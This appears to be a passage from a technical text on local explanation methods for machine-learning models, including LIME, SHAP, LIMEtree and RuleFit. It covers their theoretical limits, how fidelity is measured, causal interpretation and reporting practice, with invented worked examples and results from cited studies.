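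specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user picks the second when the second is true. Both are calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each and already reaches the limit, so no way of reading the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

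An invented example with one feature shows how this happens. Let u be an applicant's income, scaled to run evenly from −1 to 1, and take an applicant with u = 0. Two models compute a loan score:

f₁(u) = u − 0.9u²

f₂(u) = −u − 0.9u²

Both models give this applicant a loan score of 0 and average −0.3 over all incomes, so SHAP assigns income a score of 0.3 in both cases. But for incomes between −0.5 and 0.5, the first model's loan score rises with income and the second's falls. An applicant who took the positive SHAP score as advice to earn more would be right about the first model and wrong about the second. The general proof leaves the model unchanged inside the window and adjusts its slope outside to produce any chosen SHAP score.

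The theorem does not cover LIME, which Bilodeau and colleagues list among the methods that lack the two properties. Their experiments included a version of LIME, but it adds random noise to the features instead of using presence vectors, so the results provide little evidence about the usual procedure for text and images. LIME still has no guarantee, because the argument about two models that agree on M applies to it too. The proof for SHAP doesn't extend to conditional averaging, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result there.

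The original theorem shows that a method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP does, may still fail to answer the user's question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* incorrectly describes it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

A worst-case guarantee could fail because of models nobody would train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They asked whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods, including plain gradients and the noise-based LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. Each pixel was a feature in the image tests, so we can't infer from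 these results how well scores for whole regions would have done.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone left possible. For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP with marginal averaging is never informative. The scores for an input x depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for rows that share at least one value with x. A deep enough tree can assign any outputs to any finite set of other rows, in boxes too small to affect those scores. Explaining any finite number of additional inputs doesn't help.

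If the user knows that the tree has at most a certain depth, SHAP becomes informative, because the depth limits how many branches the tree can have. These results concern only what a user can conclude with certainty. An explanation might still make some models more probable than others, which may be enough for someone looking for bugs. Günther and colleagues accept that use and warn about high-risk decisions.

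### Asking a narrower question

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to summary statistics, such as an average or a p-value, which are useful only if people know which question they answer. They argue that "Which features are important?" is too vague because different methods answer it differently. They recommend designing explanations for specific questions.

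Some specific questions can be answered by querying the model directly, without importance scores. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether raising one feature by up to 0.05 can raise the output by 0.01, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature. Querying the model at five evenly spaced values is enough to tell a rise of that size from no change. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of such effects without false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, and the analyst must know a limit on how fast the output can change, because otherwise it could jump between two queried values.

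SHAP scores can also show whether a column is safe to discard, if the analyst computes them on the right rows. Scientists often average the size of a column's scores over their data and discard the column if the result is close to zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a counterexample in which the data points form a ring in two dimensions. The first column's score is zero at every point on the ring, although the model uses that column. This happens because the SHAP calculation also averages in the model's outputs away from the ring, which cancel the column's effect.

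They shuffle each column separately before computing the scores, so the rows include combinations that never occur in the data. If a column's score is zero for every possible combination, the model does not use the column on any of them. If the average size of the scores is small, removing the column has only a small effect. This also holds for Kernel SHAP values.

The shuffled test can keep columns the model doesn't need. In the earlier loan example, every applicant had either both a job and a salary or neither, so a model that requires both could decide the same way with only one of the two columns. But shuffling creates applicants with a salary and no job, and the model treats them differently from applicants with both, so the test keeps both columns.

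## Which claims about the model does the explanation support?

A user who sees a LIME explanation of a wolf photograph might write that the model relied on the snow. That claim could be about a thousand partly greyed-out images, about other photographs, or about wolves. The table lists five claims that people draw from such explanations, ordered from weakest to strongest. In its invented example, LIME cuts the photograph into 30 superpixels, and the one showing the snow under the animal has a coefficient of 0.30 for "wolf".

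| What the claim is about | Example | Evidence needed beyond the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled masked images | In these 1,000 images, the "wolf" output was higher with the snowy region visible | Only a record of the images and outputs |
| The whole cube | The same is true on average over all 2^30 masked images | A second random sample, or an estimate of the sampling error |
| Real inputs near x | Similar photographs without snow would get a lower "wolf" output | The model's outputs on such photographs |
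| The model's use of a concept | The model treats snow as a sign of wolves | Tests that change the snow and little else, in many photographs |
| Causes in the world | Snow attracts wolves | Data about wolves, and causal assumptions |

The order reflects how much evidence each claim needs. A stronger claim can be true when a weaker one is false. For example, a model that generally uses snow may not use it in one photograph.

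### Rewriting the sentence

"The model relied on the snow" mentions none of the choices that produced the number. The strongest version that the procedure supports is something like this:

*Over 1,000 copies of this photograph, each with about half of its 30 regions painted mid-grey at random, the "wolf" probability averaged about 0.30 higher when the snowy region was visible, with more complete copies counting for more.*

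This version specifies the components (30 regions), the replacement value (mid-grey) and the weighting, all of which a reader needs to interpret the number. It drops the word "relied" and uses "snowy" only to identify the region.

Extending the sentence from the sample to all 1.07 billion masked images only requires estimating an average. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and all samples count equally, the difference between two groups of about 500 images has a standard error of about 0.013. The average difference over all the masked images is then very probably between 0.27 and 0.33. This is much more reassuring than the worst-case sample sizes in Garreau and Mardaoui's convergence theorem. But it covers only the average, and the snow may have no effect or the opposite effect in some of the images.

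Measuring how well the whole surrogate fits takes more care. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) point out in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that, as far as they know, LIME software doesn't hold back any samples for testing, so the surrogate can overfit. With 196 coefficients and 1,000 masked images, as in Jain and colleagues' experiment, ordinary least squares would reach an average R² of about 0.2 even if the model's outputs were pure noise. The remedy is to measure the fit on a second, newly drawn set of presence vectors.

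### Fidelity depends on the inputs

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures fidelity by the average squared disagreement between the surrogate and the model on a stated distribution of inputs. For presence vectors this is

D(g, f) = E[ (g(z) − f(h_x(z)))² ], with z drawn from the stated distribution

Lower values mean closer agreement. The number is hard to judge alone, because a model whose output barely changes is easy to match. Burger therefore compares the surrogate with a reference predictor r, such as a constant:

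skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

A skill of 1 means exact agreement, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative value means worse than the reference. If r is the model's average output on the same inputs, skill equals R².

The invented review "not bad honestly" shows how much the explanation depends on the distribution. The table compares two of the surrogates from the earlier discussion of kernel width. One uses a very narrow kernel, so it is fitted only to the full review and the three texts with one word missing. The other is fitted to all eight texts with equal weights.

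| Surrogate | Disagreement on the full review and one-word deletions | Disagreement on all eight texts |
|---|---|---|
| Very narrow kernel | 0 | 0.164 |
| Equal weights | 0.040 | 0.039 |

A report of "perfect fidelity" for the narrow-kernel surrogate would be correct only for the four texts closest to the review. Across all eight texts, the surrogate does much worse than always predicting the average, which has a disagreement of 0.061. For the empty text, it predicts a probability of −0.32, while the model outputs 0.50.

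Burger found the opposite pattern, with a surrogate that fit better far from the explained input than close to it. The data were 2,000 points in two interlocking half-moons, and the model was a small neural network. Burger explained 50 points where the network's probability was close to 0.5. For each, Burger added random noise to the coordinates, fitted a logistic formula to the network's outputs at 3,000 noisy points, and tested it on 4,500 others.

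| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The overall score mostly reflects distant points, because there are so many of them. At the explained points, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. The test was hard for the surrogate, because every explained point lay on the network's decision boundary and the noise was wide for data only about three units across. But users often ask for explanations of borderline cases, and they couldn't tell from an overall skill of 0.74 that the surrogate might be this far off.

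### No free lunch

Han and colleagues proved a general version of this problem, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a surrogate's error is at most ε everywhere in one neighbourhood of x. Then there is always another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over all inputs of the error of g ]

G is the family of allowed surrogates, and d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case error of any surrogate in G. The proof uses the input where the chosen surrogate's error is largest. By definition, that error is at least d(f, G). The new neighbourhood is the straight line from x to that input.

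The theorem guarantees less than its name suggests. The bad neighbourhood is constructed around the worst input, and a user may have no interest in it. The theorem also concerns the largest error, while fidelity scores usually report an average. If the model belongs to the family, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem gives no useful bound. In practice, nobody can identify the best explanation without first specifying which inputs it should cover.

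The theorem requires f and g to take the same inputs. LIME's f and g don't, and Han and colleagues write that fitting a surrogate on ones and zeros to a model with continuous inputs is "not true function approximation". But the combined function F(z) = f(h_x(z)) takes presence vectors, so the argument works for F on the cube. The bad neighbourhood can be any set of presence vectors that includes the one where the surrogate's error is largest. For the review's narrow-kernel surrogate, that is any set containing the empty text.

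The same dependence affects comparisons between explanation methods, because a test that deletes components favours methods that also delete them. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a network that estimates countries' life expectancy from 20 factors. They changed the factors that each method ranked lowest and checked how little the output changed. When they set those factors to zero, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which delete components, were among the best methods. When they added random noise instead, methods based on the model's slopes did best.

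### Real inputs near the explained one

A surrogate can match the model on the entire cube and still be useless for inputs next to x. Han and colleagues use sine waves to show this. Suppose a model with one input outputs sin(πx), and we explain the input x = 1 with 0 as the replacement value. The output is 0 whether the component is on or off, so the coefficient is 0 and the fit is perfect. But the model outputs 0.31 at x = 0.9 and 1 at x = 0.5.

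For a second, similar photograph, the surrogate returns little more than its constant term, because nearly every component counts as absent. Claims about similar photographs therefore have to be based on the model's outputs for those photographs.

For tables, software can encode real rows and compare the surrogate's outputs with the model's. It matters here whether the sampled rows resemble real ones. In a second experiment, Burger added normally distributed noise to five numerical columns of census records, and 72.9% of the resulting rows were physically impossible. Noise that preserved the correlations between columns did no better, at 73.2%. Most of the impossible rows had negative capital gains or losses. Many people have zero in both columns. For them, the noise makes each value negative about half the time, so at least one is negative about three quarters of the time. Drawing complete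 records from the 150 nearest real ones produced no impossible rows.

These two experiments sample the model's raw inputs without using presence vectors, so the 73% is not a failure rate for LIME. In a third experiment, LIME's sampler produced only 0.2% impossible rows, but that experiment left out the two capital columns that had caused most of the impossible rows earlier. A separate check flagged 36% of LIME's rows as unusual, compared with 10% of the real records Burger had set aside.

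The third experiment did use LIME, on a random forest and 250 census records. Burger turned off the binning of numerical columns, so only the four categorical columns were on/off components. Burger fitted each surrogate to one kind of sample and tested it on the 50 nearest real records that were not used to train the forest or fit the surrogate.

| Rows used to fit the surrogate | Top-ranked column differs from the first run | Squared disagreement on real neighbours |
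|---|---|---|
| Nearby real records, first run | – | 0.0064 |
| Nearby real records, drawn again | 8% | 0.0064 |
| The same records, all columns shuffled separately | 20% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampler | 90% | 0.0172 |

Shuffling changed the top-ranked column in a fifth of the explanations but barely affected fidelity. Good agreement with the model on real neighbours therefore doesn't show which column matters most, because several sets of coefficients can agree with it about equally well. LIME's own sampler did much worse. Some of that gap is expected, because it draws from the spread of the whole training set, while the other samplers drew from the same kind of nearby records that Burger used for testing. Burger notes that the comparison changes several things at once, so it can't isolate one cause.

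### Does the model use snow?

The wolf classifier offers unusually good evidence about a concept because Ribeiro and colleagues also recorded its predictions on other photographs. But a light background had the same effect as snow, so the classifier may have learned to respond to brightness rather than to snow. The coefficient of the snowy region would be the same either way.

To tell the two apart, someone would have to show the classifier huskies on white sand and wolves on snow in deep shadow, or edit snow into pictures that lack it. Edited pictures need a control, such as replacing one patch of grass with another, because the editing itself may affect the output.

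It also helps to explain more than one class. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a dog photograph in which the highlighted areas for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Those maps come from a different method, but the same problem can arise here. If the snowy region has a large coefficient for "wolf", "husky" and "flute" alike, we learn little from it about how the model recognises wolves.

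Researchers can test the explanation method by planting a known cue. For text, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends a procedure by Bastings and colleagues in which researchers insert an artificial giveaway word into the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the explanations rank it near the top. Success shows that the method can find that kind of cue in that kind of model, but it doesn't show what a different model has learned from unaltered data.

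### Is switching off a causal intervention?

Researchers disagree about whether switching off a component reveals a cause. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) call the effect of changing one of a model's inputs "inherently association-based". In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) treat the same change as an intervention. Most of the disagreement disappears once we specify whether the effect is on the model's output or on the real-world outcome the model predicts.

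For Janzing and colleagues, the effect is on the model's output. They distinguish a property of an object from the number that someone enters into the model. A patient has a temperature, and the patient's record has a temperature field. An analyst can change the field and leave the patient as he is. The program computes its output from the fields, so the fields cause the output, whatever causes what in the patient. If the analyst sets the inputs in S and lets the others vary as they do in the data, the expected output is

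E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The "do" marks values that somebody sets rather than observes. The right-hand side is SHAP's marginal average. Lundberg and Lee introduced it as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that it is the correct definition. Changing one field in a record doesn't change the others, so the calculation should not use that field's value to infer theirs.

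Their argument also explains why, in the earlier loan example, conditional averaging gave 0.25 to a salary column that the model ignored, even though Shapley values should give zero to any component that has no effect. The result is consistent with that guarantee because the guarantee applies to the function on presence vectors, not to the model f, and that function's value can change when we switch salary off.

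Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, in which marginal averaging came closer to the true contributions. These experiments add little to the argument because they defined a column's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly what marginal averaging computes for a linear model.

Cheng and colleagues ask about effects on the outcome in the world. If a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales, raising the sales figure raises the prediction, but banning ice cream would save nobody. They prove that a column has a non-zero average effect in the model exactly when it is a direct cause of the outcome, under these conditions:

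1. The independences in the data match those in the true causal structure.
2. The model has learned the probabilities in the data exactly.
3. The data leave out no relevant variable.
4. None of the columns is an effect of the outcome.

The ice cream model violates the third condition if it has no column for temperature. Ribeiro and colleagues' flu example violates the fourth, because sneezing and headaches are effects of flu. The positive coefficients on these symptoms can be correct and useful to a doctor, but they don't show that the symptoms cause flu. No trained model meets the second condition exactly, so the theorem is more useful as a list of things to check than as a justification for causal claims.

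A surrogate that agrees closely with the model isn't guaranteed to predict the outcome well. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network over the whole dataset, using raw inputs. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. On the actual costs, the network scored 0.87, the surrogate 0.67, and a linear model trained directly on the costs 0.78. For a linear summary of what drives insurance costs, a reader would have done better to use the model trained directly on them.

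Switching off a component is a real intervention on the model, but it supports claims only about the specific change made. If painting the snow grey lowers the "wolf" output, then having those pixels rather than grey ones affects the output in that setting, though the fall may partly be a reaction to the grey. Finding no effect proves even less. *Null importance* (2026) counts a variable as causally irrelevant only if the distribution of the outcome stays the same whichever possible value the variable is set to. A presence vector compares the original value with one replacement, or with an average over several, so it can show that an input matters but not that it is irrelevant.

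*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists three causal claims from published papers as unsupported without strong further assumptions: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by its score, and that it matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. The warning is right about the last two, but too strict about the first if the claim names the comparison. For example, "The model predicted 'wolf' because this region was snowy and not grey" is a causal claim that a single query can confirm without any assumptions about wolves.

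### Must a surrogate be wrong?

Rudin's objection is more basic. She argues that explanations "must be wrong," because if a surrogate matched the model everywhere, nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and if users can't tell which explanations are wrong, she says, they can trust neither the explanations nor the model. For decisions such as bail and parole, she recommends models simple enough to need no surrogate.

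The argument is sound for a surrogate meant to replace the model on every input. But a claim can be limited to a stated set of inputs, and a surrogate can be exactly right on that set without making the model redundant. For example, the surrogate of a linear image model matches the model on every masked image but can't replace it, because the surrogate can't take a photograph as input. Users can also check for disagreements on any inputs they can query, so they needn't remain in doubt about which tenth is wrong.

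A badly fitting surrogate can also support a true claim. The rewritten sentence about the wolf describes an average difference, which is correct even if the surrogate predicts individual images poorly. Rudin comes close to this view when she writes that many of these methods compute useful "summary statistics of predictions" and proposes calling them that instead of explanations. Han and colleagues similarly describe an explanation as a simplification that is accurate enough to be useful.

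The weakness of this reply is that a true statement may not answer the question someone asked. A defendant who wants to know why a model rated him dangerous learns little from an average over altered versions of his file. Rudin's objection still applies there, especially since she reports that a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use.

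Rudin's other example concerns surrogates that use the wrong variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the variables, and concluded that the system depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate can predict the scores well from race and still misdescribe how COMPAS calculates them.

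Marginal sampling avoids the simplest form of this mistake because it changes one column and leaves the others alone. If race is not among the model's inputs, changing it has no effect on the output. Conditional averaging can reintroduce the mistake, as it did with the salary column. A report that gives only "the SHAP value of race" therefore omits which method was used, and readers need that to interpret the number.

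### What to report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for papers that use such scores. Six items concern the components and what happens when they are absent. The right-hand column applies these six to the invented wolf explanation.

| Checklist item | Entry for the wolf photograph |
|---|---|
| Features, grouping and display | 30 superpixels; the display shows the five largest positive coefficients |
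| Baseline or reference | Mid-grey, the same for every region |
| Value function or perturbation distribution | A fair coin for each region; LIME's kernel with width 0.25 |
| Sampling strategy | Independent random presence vectors |
| Budget and randomness | 1,000 samples, the random seed, and the spread of each coefficient over ten runs |
| Known failure modes | Grey patches keep the outlines of regions and may themselves affect the output |

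The display entry is easy to overlook. If the software shows only positive coefficients, a region that counts strongly against "wolf" looks the same as one with no influence. Another entry lists at least one measure of faithfulness but doesn't explicitly include the inputs on which the researchers measured it. Burger's results are a good reason to add those inputs, with separate figures for the ones close to x.

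A completed checklist lets someone else reproduce the number, but it doesn't show that the number reflects anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper collects similar results from AI research, where explanation methods give plausible answers for networks with random weights. It argues that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates.

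This means stating which questions the explanation should answer, how often each comes up, what form the explanation may take, and how to measure its errors. For LIME, the questions are presence vectors, the sampling scheme and kernel set their frequencies, the explanation is a linear formula, and the error is the squared difference.

The residual risk is the error that remains for the best explanation of the allowed form. For "not bad honestly" with equal weights, it is 0.039, or 64% of the variation in the outputs, so no linear formula describes this model well on those texts.

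Researchers should also report whether the evidence singles out one explanation. Least squares on the full cube has a single solution, so the evidence determines LIME's coefficients uniquely. There can be several equally good solutions when LIME limits the number of components. Suppose a model calls a review positive if it contains "superb" or "brilliant", and the review contains both. If the explanation may use only one word, either fits equally well, and the software's choice is arbitrary. The paper works through the same problem for a network with two redundant pathways and recommends reporting all the equally good explanations. Evidence from masked inputs alone can't single out one account of how the model behaves on other inputs, because two models can agree on every masked input and differ elsewhere.

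The remaining requests are for a measure of uncertainty, a statement of whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or about the model's internal mechanism, and a comparison with a system that has learned nothing. For the comparison, researchers give copies of the network random weights, run the same method on each copy and compute

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

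where B is the number of copies. Twenty copies are enough for a p-value of 0.048. The paper tried this on BERT, a language model, using simple classifiers that predict a film review's sentiment from the model's internal activations. The classifiers beat chance at every layer of the trained model. At no layer could the test distinguish them from classifiers trained on 100 random copies.

That experiment didn't involve presence vectors, but the same comparison would be useful for the wolf example. Snow is often the brightest part of a photograph, so painting it grey changes the input a great deal. If LIME also highlighted the snow for many copies of the classifier with random weights, the highlight would be weak evidence that training had taught the classifier anything about snow. Someone who can only query a deployed model can't randomise its weights, but they can shuffle the recorded outputs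 among the presence vectors and fit the surrogate again. This shows how large the coefficients get by chance, but it can't detect an effect of brightness.

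## Can the on/off units be fitted to the model's own behaviour?

LIME chooses its components, including the quartile bins it uses for tables, before it queries the model. Sokol and Flach argue that for tables the cuts should be based on the model's outputs. A bin is a good unit if the model gives similar outputs for all the inputs in it, because then "sugar between 40 g and 80 g" is enough to predict the output. If the outputs vary widely within the bin, readers can understand the label but learn little from it about the model.

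### Scoring a set of boxes

Cuts in several columns divide the rows of a table into boxes. Sokol and Flach score each box by how mixed the model's outputs are inside it. If the model returns labels, they use the Gini impurity:

L(H) = Σ p(c) · (1 − p(c)), summed over all classes c

H is the set of sampled rows in the box, and p(c) is the share of them that the model assigns to class c. The impurity is 0 if all the rows get the same label and 0.5 if two classes split the box evenly. If the model returns numbers, the score is the mean squared error:

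L(H) = average of (y − ȳ)² over the rows in H

Here y is the model's output for a row and ȳ the average output in the box. (For two classes coded as 0 and 1, this is exactly half the Gini impurity, so both scores rank the cuts in the same order.) The score for the whole set of boxes is an average weighted by the number of rows in each, written |H|:

Q = Σ |H| · L(H) / Σ |H|

A lower Q means purer boxes. Suppose we order ten food products from least to most sugar. A model labels the first three healthy, the fourth unhealthy, the next three healthy and the last three unhealthy.

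| Cut | Lower box | Upper box | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 healthy, 4 unhealthy (one box) | – | 0.48 |
| After the fifth product | 4 healthy, 1 unhealthy: 0.32 | 2 healthy, 3 unhealthy: 0.48 | 0.40 |
| After the seventh product | 6 healthy, 1 unhealthy: 0.245 | 3 unhealthy: 0 | 0.17 |

A rule based only on the data would put the cut at the median, after the fifth product, but this hardly improves on having no cut. A cut after the seventh product matches the model's labels with one exception.

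Q also measures how much is lost when LIME merges bins into a single "off" value. In the earlier example, a model returned 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 depending on which of three sugar bins a product was in. If each bin has the same number of rows, Q is 0 when the bins are separate and rises to 0.107 when the outer two are merged.

The score's one weakness is that anyone can lower Q by cutting the data more finely, since a box with a single row is always perfectly pure. A comparison is fair only if it also accounts for the number of boxes.

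### A tree that makes its own regions

An ordinary regression tree already chooses its cuts this way. At each step, the training procedure tries the possible cuts in every column and keeps the one that lowers the weighted squared error most. Sokol and Flach therefore recommend using a tree to make the regions:

1. Draw rows near x in the original columns and query f on them.
2. Fit a small tree to the outputs.
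3. Treat each leaf as a region, with the average output of its rows as the surrogate's prediction.
4. Read off the conditions on the path from the root of the tree to the leaf that contains x.

The same tree provides both the units and the surrogate, so the software doesn't need a separate step to turn bins into ones and zeros, or a random draw to turn the ones and zeros back into rows.

Sokol and colleagues compared a tree surrogate with a linear one on two interlocking crescents of points, one red and one blue, which a random forest had learned to separate. The linear surrogate, fitted without bins, gave the horizontal coordinate a weight of −1.10 and the vertical one 0.69. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have put part of the red crescent on the blue side. The tree gave rules that specify locations, such as predicting blue wherever the horizontal coordinate was at most 0.265 or the vertical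 one was above 0.609. The researchers chose the explained point to bring out this difference, so the example shows what a tree can do at a complicated boundary but doesn't measure how often it helps.

Unlike words or image regions, leaves can't be switched off independently. Exactly one leaf is on at a time, so switching it off means switching another on. The explanation therefore has no coefficient for sugar's contribution to the output. Instead, it gives the conditions that place this product in a group with similar outputs.

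### Trees against quartile bins

Sokol and Flach compared trees with quartile bins on four standard datasets, two for classification (wine varieties and breast cancer) and two for predicting a number (Boston house prices and diabetes progression). They tested a global version, which used one set of regions for the whole dataset, and a local version, which built new regions for each row from its neighbours. A row's neighbours were the rows no farther from it than 30% of the largest distance between any two rows.

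Trees needed far fewer regions for the same purity. For the two numerical tasks, the table gives the size at which a tree overtook the quartile bins.

| Dataset | Version | Boxes in use with quartile bins | Leaves in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Global | 441 | 80 |
| Housing | Local | 337 | 64 |
| Diabetes | Global | 428 | 224 |
| Diabetes | Local | 245 | 112 |

These are the bins at their best, before LIME merges them into on/off values. Smaller trees were enough to beat the merged version.

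The figures are less impressive given the size of the datasets. The diabetes data contain 442 patients, so with 428 boxes nearly every patient has their own box and the impurity is automatically close to zero. A tree with 224 leaves has about two patients per leaf. The researchers also scored the trees on the same rows used to fit them. On housing, the tree has a large advantage, needing less than a fifth as many boxes, but 80 regions are too many for a readable explanation.

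A bigger limitation is that the test involved no black-box model. Sokol and Flach used the true prices and diagnoses in place of a model's outputs and wrote that this did not affect the validity of the experiments. The test does support their general point that cuts informed by the labels need fewer regions. But a model's outputs often change more smoothly than real house prices, and a tree can only approximate a smooth slope with a series of steps, so we can't infer from the sizes in the table how large a tree an actual model would need.

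### RuleFit: rules as switches

Researchers were taking on/off units from trees before LIME existed. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, introduced a method known as RuleFit, whose units are rules of the form

r(x) = I(first condition) · I(second condition) · …

Each I is 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, so the rule is on only if every condition holds. In the paper's example, the rule is on for people who are at least 18 and under 34, are single or live with a partner they aren't married to, and rent their home. These people are more likely to go to bars and nightclubs.

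The method grows many trees of different sizes and turns every node below the root into a rule, which gives 2(t − 1) rules for a tree with t leaves. It then fits a linear formula to the rules, with a Lasso penalty:

F(x) = a₀ + Σ a_k · r_k(x)

Tree size limits which interactions the formula can express. Trees with two leaves produce rules with one condition each, and an effect that depends on three variables jointly needs rules with at least three conditions.

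Friedman and Popescu deliberately leave the rules unscaled, which makes the fitted model less likely to use rare ones. A rule that is true for 1% of rows has a standard deviation of about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a rule that is true for half. The rare rule needs a coefficient five times as large to vary the predictions by the same amount, and Lasso penalises large coefficients. The extra penalty is sensible because few rows support a rare rule.

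A joint rule repairs the surrogate for the invented review "not bad honestly", in which the coefficient of "bad" was almost zero. If we add a unit that is on only when "not" and "bad" are both present, we can write

g(z) = 0.50 − 0.10 · (not) − 0.40 · (bad) + 0.78 · (not and bad)

This matches seven of the eight outputs exactly and misses the eighth, the full review, by 0.02. It predicts that deleting "bad" from the review lowers the output by 0.38, and the true drop is 0.40.

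However, the reader has to add two coefficients to get that number, because deleting "bad" also switches off the joint rule. Sokol and Flach object that overlapping rules violate the assumption that a linear model's features are independent. Rules taken from trees overlap severely. A tree with five leaves yields eight rules, which would allow 256 presence vectors, but only five can occur, one for each leaf. A method that drew presence vectors at random would therefore mostly draw impossible ones. RuleFit avoids this by starting from real rows.

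RuleFit was designed to predict outcomes. Imitating a black-box model is a separate use, but RuleFit's accuracy as a predictor is still relevant. In *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre*, Fokkema (2017) tested a newer implementation on four datasets. The new implementation predicted about as accurately as random forests while using fewer variables, and was more accurate and sparser than the original program. When rules predict that well, Rudin's advice applies, and it may be better to deploy them instead of the forest.

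### LIMEtree: one tree for several classes

LIMEtree, which Sokol and Flach published in full in 2025, replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a regression tree. For images and text, the on/off units are still the usual regions and words, chosen in advance. The model's outputs determine how the tree combines these units but not where their boundaries are.

One tree covers several classes, and each leaf holds a probability for every class. LIME would fit separate surrogates for "tennis ball", "golden retriever" and "Labrador", and the user would have to reconcile them. In LIMEtree, all three probabilities come from the same masked images. (Sokol and Flach warn that the averages in a leaf may add up to more than 1, but this can't happen when each average covers the same inputs with the same weights.)

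The basic method adds splits until the error falls below a limit set by the user. A second version then corrects the leaves:

1. For each leaf, find the presence vector with the most ones that leads to it.
2. Build that masked input and query f.
3. Overwrite the leaf's prediction with f's output.

For "not bad honestly", a tree that splits first on "not" and then on "bad" has four leaves, each covering two texts.

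| Leaf | Average output | Fullest text in the leaf | Overwritten value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.79 | not bad honestly | 0.80 |
| "not" only | 0.40 | not honestly | 0.40 |
| "bad" only | 0.10 | bad honestly | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.50 | honestly | 0.50 |

The corrected tree is exactly right for the four texts in the third column. A user can trust that removing "bad" from the review lowers the output from 0.80 to 0.40. The tree is still off by 0.02 for "not bad", which shares a leaf with the full review.

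This guarantee holds if the model always returns the same output for the same input and each presence vector corresponds to exactly one input. The second condition can hold for text and images but not for binned tables.

The surrogate tree is exact on every presence vector only if it has a leaf for each one. Eight regions require 256 leaves, and 20 require more than a million, with as many queries to the model. Such a tree just lists all the model's outputs and simplifies nothing. Sokol and Flach reply that users don't have to look at the whole tree. The software can show them a single result, such as the smallest change that would alter the prediction, which doesn't get longer as the tree grows. This is a good defence of the explanations, but it makes the tree largely unnecessary, because the software could search the model's recorded outputs directly.

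### How well LIMEtree fits

Sokol and Flach tested LIMEtree on three image datasets and two tabular datasets, each with its own model. For the images, they used black as the replacement value and queried every presence vector. They measured error as half the sum of the squared errors for the three most likely classes, averaged over the inputs with more weight on those closer to x.

| Dataset | LIME | Basic tree | Tree with overwritten leaves | Tree without a depth limit |
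|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.069 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Wine | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.580 | 0.008 |
| Forest cover | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.351 | 0.007 |

The basic trees had two thirds of the maximum depth. The overwritten trees had three quarters of it for images and the full depth for tables. Overwriting the leaves made the results much worse on the tables, where the output for one row replaced the average for all the different rows in a leaf.

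Sokol and Flach describe the basic trees as more faithful than LIME at two thirds of its complexity. This understates the trees' complexity, because it compares the depth of a tree with the number of coefficients in a linear formula. For a photograph with eight regions, a tree at three quarters of the maximum depth has six levels and up to 64 leaves. With three classes, those leaves hold up to 192 probabilities, while three LIME surrogates contain 27 numbers, including the constants.

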